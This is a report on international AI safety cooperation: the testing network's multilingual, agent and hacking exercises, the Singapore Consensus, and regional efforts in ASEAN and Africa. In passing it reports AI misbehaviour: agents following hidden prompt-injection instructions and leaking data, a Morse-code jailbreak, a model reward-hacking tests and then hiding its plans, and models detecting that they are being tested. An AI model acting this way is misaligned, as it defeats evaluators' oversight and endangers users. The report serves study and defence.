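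Singapore's institute ran the tests in all ten languages on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the teams did not need a developer's permission. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings but slightly different computing setups, to see whether the setup affected the answers. Apart from a few repeat runs, mainly in English and Japanese, the results come from one run per language, so small differences between languages may be due to chance.

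A third model then judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People fluent in the language scored the same answers, and their verdict counted if they disagreed with the model. They could see the model's verdict while scoring, which may have swayed them. Japan's team recommended hiding it next time.

Human evaluators judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues don't reveal which model was which. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, including Japanese and Mandarin as well as languages with less training data. The gap was widest for jailbreaking. In Japan's tests, hostile instructions hidden in a prompt succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. On privacy, however, the models did worse in English than in several other languages.

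### Can a model mark the answers?

Human scoring is slow, so the members also wanted to know how far they could rely on the judge. It disagreed with the humans in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages, and the rate was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%. They disagreed most often about answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair, and the model suggested consulting a lawyer but also explained what kind of sample would work. The human rejected the answer because of that detail, although the judge had accepted it because of the warning.

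A low disagreement rate can make a judge look better than it is, because most answers are harmless and easy to mark. Japan's team published a full breakdown for 400 prompts that it gave to both models.

| Japanese answers | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Scored by humans and judge | 400 | 400 |
| Unacceptable, according to humans | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, caught by the judge | 41 | 11 |
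| Of these, missed by the judge | 40 | 19 |
| Acceptable to humans but rejected by the judge | 0 | 0 |

On these prompts, the judge and the humans disagreed about acceptability in only 59 of 800 cases, or 7%. (The 18.9% covers all the Japanese prompts and probably counts disagreements about refusals too.) But the judge accepted 59 of the 111 answers that humans had found unacceptable, more than half. Japan's team thought it showed promise as a screening tool because it never rejected an answer that humans had accepted. For safety, though, accepting an unacceptable answer seems worse than rejecting an acceptable one. An institute could trust this judge's rejections but would still have to check the answers it accepted.

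Human scoring has its own problems. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and sometimes one of them changed their mind when they saw the same answer again. Canada's Farsi results depend on a single reviewer.

### From answers to actions

The third exercise tested AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as email or a web browser. The same nine members took part, again without the United States, and published the results around the time of their Vancouver meeting. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two strands, one led by Singapore on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and one led by Britain on hacking.

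To test for fraud and leaks, the teams wrote or adapted 156 tasks and built 132 simulated tools, so that an agent could appear to send money or post a message without doing real harm. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed if it refused. Others were innocent but led the agent to a file or web page with a hidden hostile instruction, and the agent passed if it did not follow the instruction. The rest were innocent but risky, such as posting some drafts when one of them contained a password, and the agent passed if it finished the job safely or asked for clarification.

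| | Language exercise | Fraud and leaks exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | A large closed model and a smaller open-weight one, both unnamed |
| Languages | 10 | 9 |
| Size | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language |
| Average score | 85.1% and 73.7% acceptable | About 46% and 23% passed |
| Disagreement between judge and humans | Up to 18.9%, with one judge | 15–36% and 23–41%, with two judges |

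The agents scored far lower than the chat models had, and the judges were also less reliable. Seah and colleagues caution that the two exercises used different models and tests, but they think the drop probably reflects agents being harder to make safe.

A model can also pass a test without being safe. One of the models resisted leaks better in Farsi than in English, apparently because its Farsi was too weak for it to carry out the hidden instructions. Canada's team expects such models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. Failures are just as ambiguous, because an agent could fail either by leaking a password or by being unable to get a tool to work on an innocent task. France's team concluded that an overall pass rate mixing these cases is "extremely difficult to interpret".

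Even the shared English baseline varied a little. The larger model's pass rate in English is 57.1% in Canada's section, 60% in France's and 59.5% in South Korea's. The gap between the lowest and highest is four or five tasks out of 156, which is as large as some of the differences between languages.

#### Hacking tests

Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). They gave two open models 119 puzzles from two public collections. In each puzzle, the model had to find a piece of text hidden in a practice system. They gave the models ten attempts at each puzzle, then varied one setting at a time, such as the tools available or the amount of text a model could process before it had to stop.

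Most settings had little effect on the results, but the choice of puzzles had a large one. In one set of runs, the models solved between 57% and 68% of the easier collection and about a tenth of the harder one. A government that saw only the results for the easier collection would think the models much more capable than one that saw only the results for the harder collection.

The testers caused some of the failures. In one puzzle, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and that mistake alone caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of similar faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts at the easier puzzles and 13% of the other's. The affected puzzles were still solvable, but these faults make a model look less capable than it is, and underestimating a model's hacking ability is more dangerous than overestimating it.

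### What smaller members give and get

In the exercises, Kenya's team checked Kiswahili translations, scored answers and helped analyse the hacking results. It also wrote ten fraud tasks and matching tools, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation. Singapore's team adapted the tasks for Hindi speakers by replacing Safaricom and M-Pesa, a Kenyan phone company and mobile-money service, with the Indian equivalents Airtel and Airtel Money.

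These results would be hard to get any other way, and a Kenyan hospital that relied on English test results would miss them. In Kiswahili, the larger agent passed about 51% of tasks and the smaller one 20%. The smaller agent refused none of the 29 malicious requests for sensitive information, and the larger one compiled patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them. In the earlier exercise, the judge failed to recognise a refusal that began "Samahani, siwezi", Kiswahili for "Sorry, I can't".

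In return, smaller members get testing methods they can reuse. Singapore wrote the scoring guides and a spreadsheet calculator for the metrics, and it put the language tests on Moonshot, a free testing toolkit that anyone can use. Kenya can rerun the tests on a newer model and compare the results. But it can't use the published scores to choose a product, because the models are anonymous in both reports. The anonymity fits the stated aim of improving methods and may make it easier to cooperate with developers.

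The division of labour shows how unequal the members are. Seven of the nine participants ran models at some point in the two exercises. The other two, Canada and Kenya, did translation, scoring and analysis. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Australia drew on four outside organisations for the agent exercise, including a national research agency and a university institute. France and South Korea ran extra experiments. South Korea compared models of different sizes and found that larger ones usually passed more often.

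Seah and colleagues credit 70 contributors without giving affiliations, but the names appear to be grouped by country, with about fourteen for Australia, twelve for Singapore, eleven for Britain, four for Kenya and three for Japan. By this crude count, Kenya contributed slightly more people than Japan, a far richer country. All four Kenyans had also worked on the language exercise, so Kenya's contribution depends on a very small group and would suffer if one or two of them left.

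Kenya is also missing from the Australian department's list of those represented in Vancouver, where the Network published results that the Kenyan team had helped to produce. The United States was represented, although it had not taken part in the exercise. Contributing to the Network's work evidently doesn't guarantee being represented when the directors meet. British accounts of the San Diego and Seoul meetings list the Network's members, not the attendees, so they don't show whether Kenya was present.

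### What members agreed in San Diego and Seoul

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published after the San Diego meeting, lists eight points of agreement. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat it. They should set up the model to suit the test's purpose, which may mean drawing out its best performance or imitating ordinary use. They should check the results for faults, state the uncertainty, report each test separately, and explain the main findings in terms non-specialists can follow. They should also consider how the model behaves in different languages and cultures. Most of this is ordinary scientific practice, but the joint exercises had shown that testers can easily fail to follow it.

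The members and AI companies left five questions open:

- whether every test should rest on a theory of how the ability it measures could cause harm
- what to prioritise when money and staff are short
- how much to publish when the details could help someone misuse a model
- how flexible report templates should be
- how to test a whole AI product and not just the model inside it

In July 2026, the Network met in Seoul and completed its first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026). The members wrote it for outside evaluators who test models for governments and businesses. It covers only existing tests that software can score automatically. It does not cover tests of agents or safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, or advice on interpreting results.

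A tester can often raise a model's score by rewording the questions or changing the model's settings. If the tester makes these adjustments using the same questions that produce the final score, that score will overstate the model's ability. NAAIMES therefore suggests dividing the questions into three groups. With a 200-question test, a tester might examine 4 questions by hand, use 146 to adjust the wording and settings, and keep 50 unseen until the final run. If the model scored 80% on the 146 and 60% on the 50, the tester should report 60%.

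Other recommendations correspond to problems seen in the joint exercises. The advice is to check an automated judge against human scores on a representative sample, run each question several times, and try a small batch first to catch faults. Evaluators are also advised to read transcripts for signs that a model has cheated or has noticed that it is being tested. In Seah and colleagues' earlier English tests, agents appeared to know they were in a simulation at least seven times. One of these agents made up personal data while advising that such exercises be conducted responsibly.

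Members also published their own answers to some of the open questions, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to start from the decision the test will inform, run a cheap test first, and go further only if it finds a signal. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department, ISED, argues for sharing as much as possible except details that would help someone build a weapon, launch a cyberattack or defeat a safeguard. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for testing whole products because people use AI through applications, not bare models.

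The French and Singaporean answers matter most to adopting countries. A Kenyan regulator is more likely to have to test a bank's chatbot than an unreleased frontier model, and it will have few people to do so. But the guide does not settle which steps such a regulator could safely skip. NAAIMES says it is an open question which steps evaluators should prioritize when they lack the resources for all of them, and whether less resource-intensive versions of tests count as good practice.

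Members plan to write guidance on agents next. Some are already studying agents in smaller groups. For example, Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026* mentions a joint study with South Korea on whether agents leak data during routine tasks.

### Access, powers and American participation

Members can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, but only after release, when it is too late to stop people from downloading them. To test a closed model before release, an institute needs the developer's cooperation. Even a willing developer controls much of what evaluators see. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make the results useful now that leading companies have promised outsiders access to their operations. Nothing in the Network's published work obliges a company that cooperates with one member to cooperate with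 the other nine.

The Network also has no power to act on a bad test result, and the EU's AI Office is the only one of its members' testing bodies that has any. The guide could still have some legal effect through the EU, though so far this is only a possibility. The EU's code of practice requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and the guide describes how to achieve both. If the AI Office came to expect developers to use these methods, Kenya and Singapore would have helped shape a standard that they could not impose themselves.

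The Network's membership is narrow. China and India are not members, although the members planned to meet at India's AI summit in February 2026. Kenya is the only African member, and there are none from Latin America. The exercises partly made up for this by testing models in languages spoken by immigrant communities in member countries. Canada scored the answers in Farsi and Cantonese, Australia those in Mandarin, and Singapore those in Hindi. The members learned something about how models behave in those languages, but Iran, China and India had no say in what counted as harm. Canada's Cantonese reviewer, for example, judged the answers by the laws and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and a reviewer in Hong Kong might have judged them differently.

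The United States has influenced the Network's work, although its institute took no part in either exercise. The hacking tests used the institute's version of one of the puzzle collections, and the United States hosted the San Diego meeting. The 2026 guide builds on a draft by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses the institute, and refers readers to that draft throughout. In February 2026, NIST (2026) noted that the consensus from San Diego reflected much of its own work, and said the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network.

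The joint exercises would probably continue if the United States withdrew, since the other nine members have already run them without it. But those members would lose a major source of technical drafts and the only member with direct authority over American developers. They could still publish a finding that an American model was unsafe in Kiswahili, but they would have less chance of getting the problem fixed.

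## Singapore as a convener of safety research

Singapore, a city-state of about six million people, ran much of the Network's testing. It also works with Chinese institutions, which the Network leaves out. In 2025 and 2026 it hosted meetings where scientists from American and Chinese institutions drew up shared lists of the safety problems that most need research. It also provides free testing tools and trains officials from other small states. In September 2026 it raised the idea of a UN treaty on AI.

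### Why Singapore does this

Singapore depends on technology from both superpowers. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, doesn't expect Southeast Asia to compete with them in building frontier models. According to IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026), he thinks the region could excel at using AI, which requires access to the technology and open supply chains. International bodies also matter more to a country that can't protect its interests by force. Ambassador Burhan Gafoor told the UN General Assembly that for small states like Singapore the multilateral system is "an existential necessity" (*Statement by Ambassador Burhan Gafoor at the Informal Plenary Meeting*).

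Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, said at a panel in New Delhi in February 2026 that a small state can't dictate rules for AI systems from elsewhere, but it can turn scientific findings into policy and check whether the policy works, according to Digital Watch's summary in *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). She gave the example of airports, where authorities set the distance between aircraft on a runway only after long research, testing and simulation.

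Singapore has paid for some of that research. Its AI Safety Institute grew out of a centre at Nanyang Technological University that the government set up in 2022 with S$50 million. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which promotes and regulates the digital industry, also points other governments to two open-source toolkits. IMDA's *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024) explains that AI Verify is for older kinds of AI and combines automated tests with checks on matters such as transparency and accountability. Project Moonshot, which the Network used for its language tests, is for generative AI. It combines standard question sets with red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A regulator in Fiji could use either toolkit without paying for a licence, but it would need someone who could run the tests and interpret the results.

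### The 2025 Consensus

More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025. The meeting produced a list of research problems, which *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out under three headings. Of the eight scientists on the planning committee, three worked at American universities, two at Tsinghua University in Beijing, two at the Mila institute in Montreal and one in Singapore.

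The other contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. People from the British, French, Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean testing institutes and the EU's AI Office also contributed, but nobody from the American institute or any African institution did. Everyone took part as an individual, so their participation did not commit their employers to anything.

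The committee wrote a draft from existing work, mainly the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that 33 governments backed, and research agendas from bodies such as the British institute, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It sent the draft to all participants, took written and in-person comments, and revised the text several times to keep the points they broadly agreed on. This method tends to produce a long list, since adding a topic is easier than persuading a hundred people to rank one topic below another. The committee also left out research on AI policy. This probably helped, because American and Chinese participants would have found it harder to agree on who should regulate AI than on how to test it.

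The first area is risk assessment, or working out how likely and how severe a harm is. Current tests cannot rule out dangerous abilities. One system gave bomb-building instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, and researchers found this out only after its release. Outside testers could find more if they had deeper access, but developers worry about theft. Song and colleagues suggest infrastructure that prevents testers from seeing the model's parameters and the developer from seeing which tests they run. Hiding the tests also protects them, because a developer can't train a model to pass questions the developer has never seen.

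The second area, development, concerns building systems that do what people want. Developers have to specify the behaviour they want, check that the specification matches what users need, and then check that the finished system meets it. In one case, a developer rewarded a model for programs that passed a set of tests. This specification was wrong, because the model could meet it without solving the problems. The model found ways to do so, and wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning. When the developer trained it not to make plans to cheat, it learned to hide them.

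Control, the third area, covers what people do once a system is running. They can monitor it and step in when something goes wrong, track AI systems across the wider economy, and prepare institutions for the effects. The line between development and control depends partly on definitions. For example, a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons falls under development if it is considered part of the system, and under control if it is considered a safeguard around it.

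### What rivals can afford to share

Song and colleagues argue that competitors can share some safety research without giving up an advantage, as Boeing and Airbus do with aviation safety information. They call such research an "area of mutual interest". For example, if a Chinese laboratory discovered that a new type of model could help criminals in an unexpected way, it could warn its American competitors so that they could fix their own models. The laboratory would lose little, because it was not going to sell that ability, and it would avoid an incident that could turn the public against the whole industry. The same reasoning applies to risk thresholds, standards for managing risk, and some methods of verifying what a system does.

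They also recognise that a company may want to tell others that a model is dangerous, but that a method for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be too sensitive to share because it would also help anyone who wanted those abilities.

A bigger problem is that safety can be a selling point. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), the second edition, describes worries about reliability and security as leading obstacles to the adoption of AI agents. A company that solved those problems would win customers, so it would have a good reason to keep the solution to itself. The argument for sharing is therefore strongest for warnings, thresholds and test methods, and weakest for the techniques that make a product dependable.

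The aviation comparison also leaves out regulators. Boeing and Airbus share safety information in an industry where authorities can ground an unsafe aircraft. Few governments have comparable power over an AI model. Bengio and colleagues concede that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and ways of holding developers to account.

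### What changed in a year

The second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, drew participants from 13 countries. Chinese involvement grew. People from institutions in China held five of the fourteen seats on the new steering committee, and the contributors included staff of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, none of which appeared on the 2025 list. India's IT ministry was also new to the list.

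The text had also changed since 2025, when it reported growing evidence that models could undermine human control but judged them not capable enough to cause an actual loss of control. A year later, Bengio and colleagues described such behaviour as a major practical obstacle to safety testing, partly because some models can detect when someone is testing them. They also moved societal resilience from a subsection of control to a fourth area of its own, because misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, including least privilege (giving an agent only the permissions its task requires) and ensuring that people can interrupt it. Leading developers contributed their own practices to the companion report.

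There is little sign that the first edition changed what anyone funds. Singapore organised the second meeting to drive investment in safety research, yet the second edition's summary and introduction mention no grant or programme that resulted from the first, and say that spending on capabilities still outpaces spending on safety. Any effect would be hard to detect, because the committee took many of its priorities from agendas that the laboratories and institutes were already following. A laboratory that now works on one of these priorities may have planned to do so before the meeting. The clearest result so far is that the participants came back and large Chinese companies joined them. This suggests that they find the meetings useful, which is some achievement given relations between their governments, but it does not show that models are safer.

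### Advice for governments with few specialists

Singapore's other audience is the Forum of Small States, an informal group it helped found at the UN in 1992. The forum now has 108 members, more than half of the UN's membership. In 2022 the forum added a digital branch, and members asked for a collection of policies that had worked elsewhere. IMDA compiled one with Rwanda's technology ministry and published it as a playbook in September 2024, crediting 24 countries and two UN bodies as contributors.

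The members had reported shortages of money, data and skilled people, and home markets too small to give them much influence over AI. Much of the advice is about avoiding work that someone else has already done:

- Begin with laws that already exist, such as those on personal data, and look for gaps before writing new ones. New Zealand's privacy commissioner took the 13 principles of the country's Privacy Act and explained how each applies when an organisation trains or uses AI.
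- Rent computing power from cloud companies for ordinary purposes, and consider building data centres for sensitive ones such as national security.
- Choose a few sectors and try small projects first. Rwanda has about one doctor for every 10,000 patients, and it adapted an international framework when it introduced chatbots that help call-centre nurses decide who needs urgent care.
- Train officials for the jobs they do. A data analyst needs different lessons from a press officer.
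- Use free testing tools instead of developing new ones.

Singapore also runs one-week courses for senior and mid-level officials and for diplomats at the UN. More than 25 countries took part between 2023 and the playbook's publication.

This advice is useful for a ministry with three people working on AI, but little of it concerns frontier models. The playbook names risks such as false answers, bias, misinformation and cyberattacks, but not biological weapons or loss of control. That fits the priorities of the members, who mostly asked how to get more out of AI. It also means that the forum's 108 states have not agreed on anything about the dangers the scientists focused on in 2025 and 2026.

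### The proposal at the UN

Balakrishnan raised those dangers with a wider group of governments in his speech to the General Assembly on 26 September 2026. According to *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026), he warned of systems escaping control, of criminals or terrorists building weapons of mass destruction with AI, and of political and economic disruption. He thought it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for the companies. He wanted rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems can do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave.

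Balakrishnan asked governments to explore a framework convention on AI safeguards. Such a treaty first sets out principles and creates institutions, leaving most detailed obligations to later negotiations. The UN's climate convention is the best-known example. The proposal also includes common testing standards and potentially a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). Balakrishnan mentioned the International Telecommunication Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency as models for the institution.

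The first of these bodies sets technical standards, which countries have a reason to follow because their networks need to connect, while the second sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. An AI agency with inspectors would need permission from the American and Chinese governments to enter developers' premises. A standards body would require much less of the two governments, but it could not check whether developers followed its standards. Balakrishnan did not choose between the two models, and he presented the convention itself as one option among several.

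Other Singaporean officials have described a more modest starting point. Two days before the speech, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, suggested that countries with different rules could still find common ground on evaluation, incident reporting and communication (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, has also argued for common testing. In remarks quoted in GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era*, he said that "safety travels with technology" when countries agree on how to test systems and measure risk, and that incompatible rules raise costs and protect nobody.

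Balakrishnan prefers the UN because countries of every size can take part, and he cited the treaties on climate and the law of the sea as difficult but necessary negotiations. However, the United States, where most frontier developers are based, never ratified the law of the sea convention, and it might stay out of an AI treaty too.

Neither the United States nor China appears to have replied publicly to the proposal. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI that same week, and Balakrishnan welcomed the talks while acknowledging concerns that the resulting safeguards were thin. Smaller powers offered support. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a common legal framework in his own UN speech. More than twenty countries and the EU signed a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, in favour of binding international oversight of frontier models instead of company self-regulation.

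Singapore also signed the declaration, although it has no such binding rules at home; its framework for generative AI is only guidance. It gives up little by supporting strict rules for companies based in other countries, so the governments of those countries may discount its support.

### Can other small states copy it?

A two-day meeting costs far less than a data centre, and Singapore is not the only small state to have led talks on AI. Slovakia presided when the OECD adopted its AI principles in 2019 and chaired the group that updated them in 2024. The principles are not binding, but the playbook lists the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty among the texts they later informed. A non-binding text can therefore shape binding law a few years later, which is the best answer to the complaint that convening achieves nothing. The Singapore Consensus may be harder to turn into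 law because it lists research questions, whereas the OECD's text contained principles and a definition of AI that lawmakers could borrow.

Slovakia also worked inside an organisation that already had members, staff and procedures, whereas Singapore built its meetings largely with its own officials. IMDA supplied four of the seven people in the 2026 secretariat, about as many as Kenya's entire team for the Network's tests of agents. Few small states could spare that many officials. Estonia's economy ministry says in the playbook that small states often lack powerful computers and advanced research. A Libyan official adds that the gaps among small states are also wide, with some advancing quickly and others "still feeling their way" for lack of money and experience.

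Singapore's standing with both the United States and China would be even harder to reproduce. Taiwan has the wealth and the engineers, but it could hardly host researchers from Chinese state institutions. EU members can pay for meetings, but the EU is investigating some of the American companies that would have to attend. A poorer country aligned with neither power might be acceptable to everyone but unable to afford the staff.

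Having many more conveners would not necessarily help, because perhaps only a few hundred researchers are central to these discussions, and a rival conference would compete for the same people. Most small states would probably gain more by sending someone to Singapore's meetings, or by contributing test questions in their own languages, than by trying to host an equivalent. Rwanda took a similar approach when it compiled the playbook with Singapore, which allowed it to share examples from Rwandan hospitals and universities with the rest of the forum.

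## Regional cooperation in Southeast Asia and Africa

Governments that can't staff an AI safety institute alone could share one with their neighbours. Southeast Asian leaders agreed in October 2025 to create a regional network for AI safety, and African ministers endorsed a continental AI council and a $60 billion fund in April 2025. By December 2026 both regions had agreed on many texts, but neither new body seems to have published a test of an AI model, and nobody appears to have paid into the African fund.

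### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has eleven members, ranging from Singapore to Timor-Leste. Its work on AI began with guidance. ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao (2025), in *SG Dr Kao Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit*, lists a guide to AI governance and ethics from February 2024, then an expanded guide and a "Responsible AI Roadmap" that digital ministers approved in January 2025. Kao called the first guide a baseline.

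At the same January meeting, ministers backed a Malaysian proposal for a safety network. A Malaysian government centre then studied its feasibility and consulted the other members, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025). Leaders adopted the declaration creating the network, which ASEAN calls AI Safe, at their Kuala Lumpur summit on 26 October 2025 (ASEAN, 2025).

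According to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, AI Safe is to share knowledge, coordinate research, bring together experts from different fields, and help members develop safeguards. It advises a regular meeting of senior digital officials and a working group on AI governance, both of which are older than AI Safe. Governments were concerned about dangers including misinformation, fraud and harms that cross borders. Participation is voluntary and AI Safe's work will not bind members, so it can't order a test or obtain a company's records.

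The declaration left ministers to work out operating rules and a lasting source of funding, and it asked Malaysia to return with a formal proposal. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) described the expected structure as a secretariat in Malaysia under a governing council of senior officials. The Star's *Asean AI Safety Network regional HQ to be established in KL* (2025) reported that Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said the headquarters would open in early 2026.

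Ministers met in Hanoi in January 2026 and endorsed the declaration. Gobind then confirmed that the ASEAN AI Safety Network's secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026). In his statement, he described the network's purposes and location but did not mention a budget or operating rules.

It is unclear how much has happened since then. As of early December 2026, AI Safe does not seem to have announced a director, staff count or budget, or published any work, such as test results or advice. A few officials may be working there without publicity, and regional bodies often take more than a year to start.

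ASEAN bodies other than AI Safe may do the safety testing. In the *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers' Joint Statement* (2026), ministers agreed to cooperate on an AI Safe "Partnership Programme" for training and other capacity building. They assigned safety benchmarks and evaluation methods to an older ASEAN working group, which has its own programme on governance and safety testing. Under this arrangement, AI Safe would mostly train officials, and the working group would handle the technical work. The statement doesn't commit anyone to a specific amount of funding. ASEAN has a technology fund that supports a public-private dialogue on AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting 2026* (2026), but there is no sign that it pays for AI Safe.

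### Consensus among unequal members

ASEAN's charter makes consensus the basic rule for decisions, so one unwilling government can hold up an agreement. This favours texts that place no burden on any member. For example, Singapore could easily apply a rule that every bank must test its chatbot, but a country whose financial regulator has no AI staff would struggle to do so. Both can accept a guide that recommends testing "where appropriate".

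Funding raises the same difficulty. ASEAN's members pay equal shares of the budget for its main secretariat in Jakarta, so the total stays close to what the poorest can afford. AI Safe would stay small if it copied this model. Malaysia, as host, or partners such as Japan could pay for most of it, but whoever paid would have more influence over what AI Safe studies. ASEAN's charter allows some members to go ahead with economic commitments if all members agree to let them. A similar arrangement would let four or five willing governments begin testing while the others watched.

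Countries differ widely in capacity. Singapore is the only ASEAN member of the international testing network. Vietnam has chosen binding law, with a statute that took effect on 1 March 2026 and was the region's first comprehensive AI law, according to Kashyap (2026) in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*. Like the EU's AI Act, it attaches stricter duties to riskier systems. Owners of systems already in use have 12 months to comply, or 18 in health care, education and finance. An industry association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google had asked Hanoi for an 18-month delay.

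Unequal capacity can also be a reason to cooperate, because members with little expertise have the most to learn. But it makes the exchange lopsided. If Singapore supplies the tools, trainers and test results, the arrangement will look more like Singaporean aid than pooled resources, and will last only as long as Singapore finds it worthwhile.

Malaysia also hopes that a regional body will have more influence abroad. Gonzalez reports in *The ASEAN AI Safety Network to advance AI safety for the region* that Adrian Marcellus, who heads MyDIGITAL, wanted to combine members' strengths and gain a "better voice on the global stage". Phar and Li (2026), in *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own*, argue that a crisis line between Washington and Beijing would not protect Southeast Asia from the side effects of frontier AI. So far ASEAN members have mostly sought partners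 one at a time. In November 2026, ten months after the joint statement with Japan, Malaysia called for closer cooperation with China on AI rules and safeguards (The Star, *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails*, 2026). Working with both countries keeps the region's options open, though it may make a common position on frontier models harder to reach.

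### Singapore's year as chair

Singapore takes over as ASEAN chair in 2027. The chair runs the meetings and chooses which topics get attention, but cannot overrule a member. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, set out her plans in June 2026 (Baharudin, 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*). She wants more small businesses, workers and governments to use AI, data to move more easily across borders, and members to align their approaches to AI governance more closely. Singapore will also invest more in shared language models, governance toolkits and training.

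One of those shared resources, SEA-LION, already exists. Singapore developed this open-source language model and trained it on Southeast Asian languages, and users have downloaded it more than 200,000 times. Teo used the model to argue that infrastructure includes software as well as cables and chips. She also warned against a narrow idea of "AI sovereignty", since few countries could own every layer from chips to applications. She would rather countries kept the ability to choose their suppliers and govern the systems they buy.

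The toolkits and the work on aligned governance could give AI Safe a practical task. Vietnam's two compliance deadlines fall on about 1 March and 1 September 2027, both during Singapore's year as ASEAN chair. Banks and hospitals in Vietnam will need evidence about the systems they use, and a shared template for requesting it from suppliers would also be useful in the Philippines and Indonesia. It would need no treaty and very little money, but it would depend on Malaysia, which hosts the secretariat and has led the project from the start. Teo's main priority is also adoption.

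### The African Union's strategy

The African Union's executive council adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) in Accra in July 2024. Its five aims are to gain the benefits of AI, reduce its risks, build capabilities such as computing and skills, cooperate within Africa and beyond, and attract investment. These aims lead to fifteen areas of action. Only six member states (Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal) had a stand-alone national AI strategy at the time, so the document also serves as a model for the rest.

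Its chapter on safety begins with cybersecurity and describes a safe system as one that intruders can't enter and that doesn't leak data. The chapter then covers fraud, disinformation, illegal surveillance, violence against women and attacks on infrastructure. It also describes a military danger: one side's AI wrongly predicts a conflict, that side raises its readiness, and its rival's system treats this as confirmation that a conflict is coming. The chapter does not discuss AI help with biological weapons or AI systems that escape human control. Another chapter mentions "existential risks" and gives the African Union's commission the job of leading the continent's part in global debates about them.

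Under the strategy, the Union should designate a centre of excellence on AI safety and security, set up an expert group on peace and security, and hold a yearly safety conference. The first phase, in 2025 and 2026, was for developing governance frameworks and national strategies, raising funds and choosing such centres. A review follows in 2027. The main projects are due to start in 2028, four years after the strategy was adopted, which is a long time in a field where the leading models change every few months. It is unclear whether the Union has designated the safety centre or held the conference.

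The strategy does not estimate the cost of these measures. It says African governments and companies should provide most of the investment so that the continent controls its own AI, but it describes financing from Africa's private sector as insignificant. It suggests a regional fund that would combine development money, private capital and philanthropy.

### The Kigali declaration

Ministers and officials took up the idea of a fund at a summit in Kigali, Rwanda, on 4 April 2025. AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces the text they signed. The signatories were 52 states, the African Union and Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital policy across the continent. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and Tanzania, two of Africa's most populous countries, are not on the list.

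The declaration promises a $60 billion Africa AI Fund from public, private and philanthropic sources. It also promises shared data sets, regional data centres with high-performance computers, and an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI. A scientific panel is to study risks and opportunities, and an Africa AI Council is to coordinate the effort. The declaration does not specify how many processors the data centres should contain, when they should open or who would pay for them.

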